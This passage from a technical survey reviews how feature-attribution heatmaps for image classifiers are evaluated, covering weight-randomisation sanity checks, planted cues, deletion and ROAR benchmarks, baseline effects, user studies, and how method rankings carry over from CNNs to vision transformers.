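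One response is to use the basic or ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutions. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this combination on VGG-16, the later layers could change how strongly different areas of the heatmap stood out, but not the details within them. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Contrastive versions of LRP subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more specific to the class, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the underlying convergence remains. The γ-rule allows negative shares unless γ is infinite, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

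*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that these methods display the input information the network uses in its decision, and do not score how much each input matters. This could explain why the maps trace recognisable objects and change little when the network's weights change. The paper concedes that the maps are not relevance scores in the usual sense.

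The practical consequences depend on the task. Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps may be adequate for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested explanations of the question-answering model against the objects each question was about. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 outperformed a combination of rules in this test, even though this rule is among those that converge fastest on ImageNet networks. The architecture may be the reason, because the question influences the relation network's activations in the forward pass, and these activations help to determine where relevance goes, even if the rule loses most of the information from the final layers.

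## Checking whether scores reflect the network

For a real network, nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with the computed one, and judging a heatmap by its appearance is unreliable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that uses no network or training data, and some looked strikingly similar. A heatmap that traces a bird's outline may therefore look convincing simply because the photograph shows a bird.

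Researchers test faithfulness, the degree to which scores reflect what the network computes. They change the training data, the weights or the image, and check whether the scores change as faithful scores should. Every such test depends on an assumption about what that change should be.

### Planting a known cue

A tester who controls the training data can give the network a shortcut and then look for it in the heatmaps. Birchfield trains a network on images with a corner marker that correlates with the class. The network classifies 98.0 per cent of marked test images correctly but only 63.0 per cent of clean ones, so it must rely on the marker. On marked images, the highest point of the saliency map falls in that corner 96 per cent of the time, and the highest point of the Grad-CAM map always does. For a second network that never saw the marker in training, neither peak often falls there.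 This control matters because Clark and colleagues found high relevance on watermarks even in networks trained without them.

The first network's saliency map peaks in the empty corner on 56 per cent of clean images, and its Grad-CAM map does so on 92 per cent. Birchfield counts this as a success because the network still relies on that corner. But a user who didn't know about the marker would see only a highlighted patch of background.

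A cue without a fixed position is harder to find this way. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch, and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. The heatmap for such an error cannot highlight the patch, because the test image does not contain it. Finding the cause requires looking at the training images.

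Planted cues are also simpler than most of what networks learn, so a method that finds a bright marker may still misrepresent a decision that depends on many weak features.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no known answer. The weights contain everything a network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when random numbers replace them. The main version of the test works as follows:

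1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer new random weights and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downwards, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

The similarity measures in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" include rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps. The paper reports rank correlation for both signed and absolute scores. It also includes a version of the test that randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

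A companion test trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so the network can only memorise its training set. It classified more than 95 per cent of that set correctly but did no better than chance on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers had randomized weights. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it.

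The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the shape of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized. With signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by a pixel's value or its difference from the baseline, so part of the image always remains in the map. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1). Gradients of (5, −3, 2, −1) give scores of (0, 0, 2, −1), and random gradients of (−4, 1, −2, 3) give (0, 0, −2, 3). Different pixels support the class in the two maps, but without signs both maps show the same bright shape.

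### What the randomisation test can decide

The test assumes that a faithful heatmap for the trained network would differ from one for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this may be false for the images Adebayo and colleagues used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so similar heatmaps may be correct for both.

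Researchers designed tasks where the explanations for a trained network and one with random weights should differ. In one task, half of the digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to tell whether a digit is complete. In another, each image combines two ImageNet objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so it passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

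The comparison was by eye, and the tasks were designed so that training would change the early layers. Guided backpropagation could pass because those layers changed, even if it is insensitive to the later ones, as Sixt and colleagues found many propagation methods to be. The experiments do show that failure on one dataset is not enough to reject a method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity measurements to rank methods. They compared the randomisation results with those of a test that blurs the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the blurring test.

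One reason is that noise lowers SSIM. Apart from small constants, the part of SSIM that compares patterns is

2 × covariance of the two patches / (variance of the first + variance of the second)

This measure is 1 for two identical patches and about 0 for two patches of independent noise. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass the test.

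Another reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the trained lower layers intact. If these do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the strong group a positive total contribution. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the weak group then has only about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more. Residual connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should barely have changed.

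Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to choose between two methods that both respond to it. The version of their paper published in 2023 warns that the test "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion. More recent work uses it in this limited way. Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs one on VGG16 as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that averages over samples to reduce noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures.

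The result still depends on the measure. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and Kernel SHAP maps for a fully randomised VGG-16 had a low rank correlation with the original maps, but a correlation of about 0.86 when the measure compared edge directions. The superpixels come from the image, so their borders appear in the map whatever the weights are.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests leave the network alone and change the image. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixel or region with a baseline value, then the next highest, and so on, and records the target output after each step. For an image with d features, the deletion score is

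f(x without its top feature) + f(x without its top two) + … + f(x without any of its d features)

A low deletion score means that the output fell early as features were removed, so the method presumably ranked the important features first. The insertion test starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and restores the features in the same order, so a high score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both scores in the RISE paper.

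As with occlusion, a fall in the output may only mean that the partly erased image is out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels thus contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, although the original network could not use it.

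### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

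They first tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as most important. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

One study compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and two other collections of photographs, training five networks for each altered dataset. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap from the method it averages. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

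These results are weaker evidence against the base methods than they appear, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network instead of the one being explained. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful heatmap would rank that pixel highest, but the new network could learn to use the second, and its accuracy would not drop. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting several fractions of the pixels, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant copies are gone.

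The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a method marks a swan exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a swan-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise swans by that shape. A more accurate outline may reveal more about the class. Hesse and colleagues call this information leakage. They also object that each attribution method is judged on a different retrained network.

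Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that heatmaps can get a better ROAR result after losing all information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The attribution method ranks the first pixel higher for some networks and the second higher for others. ROAR deletes the higher-ranked pixel, so the label remains visible when the second pixel ranks higher. Processing every heatmap so that the first pixel always ranks higher removes any dependence on the network, but ROAR then always deletes the label and gives the heatmaps a better result.

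Blurring has a similar effect in practice. Song and colleagues smoothed heatmaps with a Gaussian filter, which uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about either. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels, smoothing improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It improved the result in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions.

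ROAR seems to give better scores to maps that remove compact areas, and random deletions show how strong this effect is. The table gives the percentage accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A rectangle or a set of scattered random pixels can be chosen for deletion without using the network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation. Hooker and colleagues used scattered random pixels as their control, so a method may beat it only because its maps are smoother.

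### How the baseline changes the ranking

Without retraining, the result of a deletion test also depends on the baseline, meaning whatever replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried baselines that included a constant value, added noise, the average of the surrounding pixels and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline, even though the network and the heatmaps stayed the same. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore look for a baseline that favours it.

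Picard and colleagues show that this happens even for a linear function. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the output is 8. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while gradient times input is (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. The table shows the deletion score for each order. The second row gives the scores when random noise between −1 and 0 is added, which lowers a feature by 0.5 on average.

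| What happens to a deleted feature | x₁ deleted first | x₂ deleted first | Ranking with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Gradient times input |
| It receives noise | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 | Gradient |

The proof for d features uses the same sums. The first feature removed affects all d terms of the deletion score, the second affects d − 1, and so on. The score is therefore lowest when the features whose removal lowers the output most are removed first. Setting feature i to zero lowers a linear output by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE rank the features of a linear function in the same order as gradient times input, so all four are optimal with this baseline. With noise, the average change is proportional to wᵢ alone.

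Picard and colleagues state the second result for noise between 0 and 1 and conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. The sign seems to be wrong, because such noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so starting with the smallest weight would give the lowest deletion score. Their conclusion holds for noise with a negative average, as in the table. In both cases, the best order depends only on the weights.

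Both rankings in the table are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution, so the choice of baseline determines which method scores better on the deletion test.

Insertion looked more reliable, since its ranking of methods on the ResNet-50 changed much less across 11 baselines. Picard and colleagues attribute this to which images contribute most to the score. They measured how unusual each partly restored image was by its distance, in the network's own features, from the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, so the test mostly gives high scores to methods that quickly make a strange image look normal to the network. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Subtracting one score from the other, a remedy earlier researchers had proposed, did not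 make the ranking stable.

A good baseline should remove information without making images look strange, but the common baselines that removed more information also made images more unusual. Most also did not count as empty, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image consisting only of the baseline. Picard and colleagues propose searching for an image that makes all the features entering the network's last layer zero. This baseline gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images normal. However, each network then has its own baseline, and the search may not find the best image.

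### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Deletion tests measure a method's average result on a sample of images. Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user could reliably infer from a score, even in principle. They treat reading a score as a statistical test in which the user chooses between two hypotheses about what the output does when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user may base the choice only on the scores, but may choose partly at random.

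Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the networks the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that, with any complete and linear method,

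specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so the scores allow nothing better than guessing. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood in question, and the baseline has some probability of lying out there. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough. For any local behaviour the user asks about, it must include functions that behave this way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions.

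Three functions of one feature show why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the question concerns values between 1.5 and 2.5.

| Function | Behaviour near 2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x − 1 | Rises | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Completeness gives the first two functions the same score, so a user who sees a score of 1 has to treat them alike. If the user answers "falls" with probability p, the answer is right for the second function with probability p and for the first with probability 1 − p. The third function is identical to the first near the input but gets a different score because it differs at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs. If the other features have no effect, the score must be the same as if this feature were the only one.

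Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rule out trained networks being less awkward than these examples, so they ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, such as wine measurements and credit applications, and three were image collections (handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different starting weights and computed scores for 20 examples. They then moved single features up and down by as much as 10 per cent of their range to find the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

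Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks there were simpler. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but the test covered only ten sampled pixels per image, each considered alone. Users of heatmaps mostly look at whole regions, and the effect of a beak or a watermark may be easier to infer than that of one pixel.

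The theorem does not cover every method or question. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features perfectly, in the worst case as well. For larger changes, one can simply query the network. Suppose its output can change by at most L times the change in the feature. To find out whether the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the user tries n random values. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, this never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with probability

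1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and is roughly 20,000 for the ten pixels of a watermark. That is more than most attribution methods need, but the user gets a guaranteed answer to a stated question.

### Whether people find errors with heatmaps

A faithful heatmap is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 participants 14 new photographs each and asked them to predict whether a CNN would recognise a cat or a horse in them. The network was a VGG16 adapted to the PASCAL VOC photographs, and the researchers deliberately kept its accuracy below the best possible so that there would be errors to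 predict. Each new photograph came with 12 similar examples. The network had been right about six of these, had missed the object in three, and had reported an object that was not there in the other three.

Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for the examples, and half saw the network's class scores, which made four groups. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence. Participants were right 60.7 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 55.1 per cent without them (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that difference is less than one extra correct answer per person, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on average. The heatmaps led people to mention the highlighted features, but Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that they may also have drawn attention away from properties that heatmaps rarely show.

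People can do better when the flaw is obvious. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing LIME explanations for ten of its predictions, participants rightly trusted it less. Alqaraawi and colleagues doubt that this result extends to networks with many classes and no single obvious flaw.

Other studies ask people what they think of the heatmaps. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated 60 gradient heatmaps on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they made the student trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people find clear, but the students did not have to find an error, and higher trust is only desirable if the classification is correct.

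Looking at many heatmaps together may be more productive than looking at them one at a time, as it was when Spectral Relevance Analysis clustered heatmaps of the horse photographs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes applying the same clustering to the relevance scores of hidden units. A person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a valid medical feature or an artefact, such as a plaster next to a skin lesion.

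Hospitals also need to know whether a heatmap can help them detect individual errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained a CNN and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per model there and at two other sites, in the United States and Vietnam. For each decision, a program measured how strongly the relevance was concentrated in the appropriate part of the chest, then used this measurement and the model's confidence to predict whether the decision was wrong.

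Adding the heatmap measurement never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the CNN, relevance in the expected area was associated with correct decisions at one hospital and with errors at another, so a detector calibrated at the first hospital got worse when it used the heatmaps. Grad-CAM's hit rate for locating the findings was at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. A radiologist might notice something in a heatmap that this single measurement misses, but Chapagai and colleagues recommend using the model's confidence to monitor such systems.

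## Whether scores carry over between architectures and training procedures

An attribution method that works well on one network may not run on another, or may run but score worse. It may also rank lower against other methods, so that the best method for a CNN is a poor choice for a transformer. Each possibility needs its own test, because every method could score worse on a new architecture while the ranking stayed the same.

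Nishankar and colleagues examined all three in August 2026. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight backbones, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes the exact outline of each object. They downloaded trained weights for every backbone and explained the class each network predicted.

### Which methods run on which networks

The three output-only methods (occlusion, RISE and LIME) and the six gradient methods ran on all eight backbones. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did too, but they needed a suitable layer for each backbone. In ViT-B/16, the base-sized vision transformer, the head uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block can't affect the logit and their gradient is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore computed the map from the normalised tokens that enter this block, where information from the patches can still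 reach the class token.

Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive blocks to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token, which the other backbones lack. AttnLRP has rules for softmax attention, but its software has none for the modified attention in newer transformers. The software can apply generic rules instead, but the result would no longer be AttnLRP, so Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank.

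Captum's standard version of LRP could not run on any of the eight backbones because each contains a type of layer it does not support. Other software can handle more networks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied LRP to both CNNs and transformers, but used the γ- and ε-rules for the CNNs and a rule that keeps only positive contributions for the transformers. Its LRP results for the two architectures therefore come from different calculations.

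A method may also run but be too slow to be practical. On a single graphics processor, Grad-CAM took about 0.03 seconds per image, integrated gradients 0.48, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and occlusion 11.0. These times depend heavily on the settings. With the settings described earlier, RISE needs at least nine times as many forward passes as occlusion, but here it was 16 times faster. SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, was slightly faster than a single gradient, so small differences between the fast methods mean little.

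### How well the heatmaps locate the object

Nishankar and colleagues judged heatmaps mainly by whether they point to the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61 in their test. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of all relevance that falls within the object's exact outline. If a heatmap has 10 units of relevance, with 4 units and the peak on a swan and the other 6 units on the water, it scores a hit in the pointing game but only 0.4 in the energy-based version, where a random map would score 0.18.

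The table lists both scores for some of the methods, including VarGrad, a variance-based variant of SmoothGrad. Linear attention is a form of attention that omits softmax and needs less compute.

| Backbone | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Integrated gradients, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
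| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a shrunken feature map | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
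| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than choosing a pixel at random. Integrated gradients still scores 0.90 on both EfficientViT networks but barely beats chance on four other transformers.

The successes look less impressive when measured by energy score. Grad-CAM, which scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, has an energy score of 0.51 there, so about half of its relevance lies outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed this score for only six of the 13 methods, and none of the six put more than 60 per cent of its relevance on the object for any backbone. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones.

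However, a faithful heatmap can score poorly on localisation. When the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap had to highlight the tag and would have failed both localisation tests. A lower score on a transformer might therefore mean that the network relies more on the background. Nishankar and colleagues also ran two tests of faithfulness, but neither settles whether this is the case. Faithfulness correlation changes random sets of features and measures whether the output responds more when their scores are higher. Its averages all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.57). The other test, faithfulness estimate, gave Grad-CAM 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, but the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

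The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because the backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. The main results come from a single random seed. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, so a pixel that gave strong evidence against the class counted as highly relevant.

### Why CAM methods fail on some transformers

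Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which gives every position access to the whole image. A missing or coarser grid does not explain the failure, because EfficientViT ends in a 7 × 7 grid of features, just like Swin-B. On 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much between positions as in Swin-B, so a position in the grid may no longer represent the corresponding part of the image.

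This explanation is incomplete, because ViT-B/16 also lets every patch attend to every other patch, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on that model. Testing the explanation properly would require two networks that differ only in their type of attention.

The explanation for Grad-CAM++ is more detailed. Its weight for a position, given earlier, simplifies to

g² / (2g² + g³S) = 1 / (2 + gS)

where g is the positive gradient and S is the sum of the feature map's activations. ResNet-50's final ReLU keeps S from being negative, so the denominator is always at least 2. Transformer activations can be negative. With g = 1, the weight is 10 if S is −1.9 but −10 if S is −2.1, so a tiny change in the image can completely change the map.

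Grad-CAM++'s general formula uses second and third derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue from this formula that the denominator is most likely to approach zero when attention connects all positions. They tested this with max-sensitivity, which measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. On Swin-B, where attention is local, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM scored almost the same (0.206 and 0.204). On ViT-B/16, where attention is global, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 and Grad-CAM 1.94. In a second run, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT-S.

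A few images account for most of the very high averages. In the second run on ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ was 2.0, but the worst image reached 523. Grad-CAM's average on the same backbone fell from 1.94 in the first run to 0.27 in the second, apparently because the second run used different code. The two methods ranked in the same order in both runs, but their values depend on the software as well as the architecture.

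### A faithfulness score for comparing architectures

Deletion tests are hard to compare between architectures. Networks respond differently to unfamiliar images with missing parts, and one network's logits may simply vary more than another's. Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score to avoid both problems:

1. Divide each image into 16 square patches.
2. Train the network further on ImageNet, deleting one random patch from half of the images.
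3. For each test image, delete every patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the relevance scores within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the falls and the sums, and average it over all test images.

With four patches, for instance, the logit might fall by 5, 3, 1 and 0 while the relevance sums are 4, 1, 2 and 0. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two patches, so the rank correlation is 0.8, and doubling every logit would not change this correlation.

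The further training adds images with one missing patch to the network's training distribution. Unlike ROAR, which trains a new network for each attribution method, this procedure uses one network for all methods. It also deletes patches at random, so their positions contain no information about the class.

The ranking of methods on ResNet-50 hardly depended on what replaced a deleted patch. Rankings with a constant colour and with random noise had a correlation of 0.99, and with a blurred image it was 0.96. Picard and colleagues had found much less stability in ordinary deletion tests.

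The table gives some of the scores. The first two rows are for the built-in explanations of networks that are interpretable by design, and the others are for post-hoc methods applied to ResNet-50.

| Explanation | Single-deletion score |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
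| RISE | 0.131 |
| Saliency map | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline, absolute values | 0.125 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 |

Even the best post-hoc method that works on any of these architectures reached only about 0.25. BagNet scored much higher, partly because the test suits its design. BagNet averages evidence from small patches, so deleting a square mostly removes the evidence its heatmap shows there. In an ordinary network, the effect of deleting one patch depends on the other patches, as it does in occlusion.

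Hesse and colleagues also compared attribution scores across networks. Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16 than on either. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and almost every method scored lower when ResNet-50 was widened. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method they examined, and removing the remaining bias terms raised nearly all the scores further. VGG networks showed the same effects of depth, batch normalisation and bias terms.

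The result for biases fits the mathematics, since gradient times input sums exactly to a ReLU network's output only when the network has no biases. The effects of depth and architecture are harder to interpret. Attribution methods may describe deep networks and transformers less accurately, but these networks may also combine patches in more complicated ways that can't be measured by deleting one patch at a time.

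The score also describes a slightly different network from the original. For ResNet-50, the further training changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The two versions are similar, but a user explaining the original can't assume that every heatmap stays the same.

### Whether the ranking of methods stays the same

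Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that run on every backbone by pointing-game score and compared the rankings for each pair of backbones. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings would average about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

Most of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without these two methods, the published scores give a mean correlation of about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises to about 0.87. Some rankings also depend on small differences in score. On MobileViT-v2, the nine remaining methods all score between 0.88 and 0.92, so a change of 0.02 can move a method several places.

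Klein and colleagues found the same exception in a larger comparison of 17 methods and 20 quality measures. For images, they used the CNNs ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT. Rankings mostly carried over between these networks, but those of the CAM methods and LRP changed more. On measures of faithfulness, Grad-CAM ranked third of 14 methods on the CNNs but between ninth and tenth of 17 on the transformer, where the comparison also included three attention methods. Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to 14th. Expected gradients ranked first on both the CNNs and the transformer.

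Results for expected gradients also show how much a ranking depends on the measure. Nishankar and colleagues tested this method under the name GradientSHAP, and it was never among the top three in their pointing game. Even measures meant to capture faithfulness can rank methods differently. In the study by Klein and colleagues, occlusion ranked third for images when the test removed whole regions, as occlusion itself does, but 16th when the test removed individual pixels.

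Hesse and colleagues reported that their ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which seems at odds with the correlation of 0.35. However, their single-deletion score measures whether relevance matches changes in the logit, while the pointing game checks only whether the highest score lies near the object. They also did not test the newer transformers, such as EfficientViT. For the two backbones in both studies, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the pointing-game rankings correlate at about 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++.

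The ranking of methods can also depend on whether scores keep their signs. Hesse and colleagues tested both signed and absolute scores. On ResNet-50, taking absolute values moves integrated gradients with a random baseline from the top of the post-hoc methods to just below the plain saliency map. Nishankar and colleagues used only absolute values, which puts methods that distinguish evidence for and against a class at a disadvantage.

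A user who moves from a CNN to an ordinary vision transformer can therefore expect many methods to rank in roughly the same order. CAM methods and LRP need testing again, and the EfficientViT results suggest particular caution with linear attention.

### Modern CNNs

A method's faults can also carry over from one CNN to another. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested five CAM methods on four CNN architectures, including the modern ConvNeXt. For each photograph, they computed heatmaps for the network's two highest-ranked classes and compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. Most methods failed, and the problem appeared across architectures and in both photograph collections.

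A large overlap between the maps for two classes can be correct. If the network's first two choices are breeds of dog, the dog's face may support both. But Williamson and colleagues also found nearly identical maps for unrelated classes. Their remedy works on any of these networks without retraining. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient for the classes the network most often confuses with it. If the gradient is (3, 1) and the average for the other classes is (2, 0), only (0, 1) remains. The resulting map shows only what distinguishes the class from those other classes, rather than everything that supports it.

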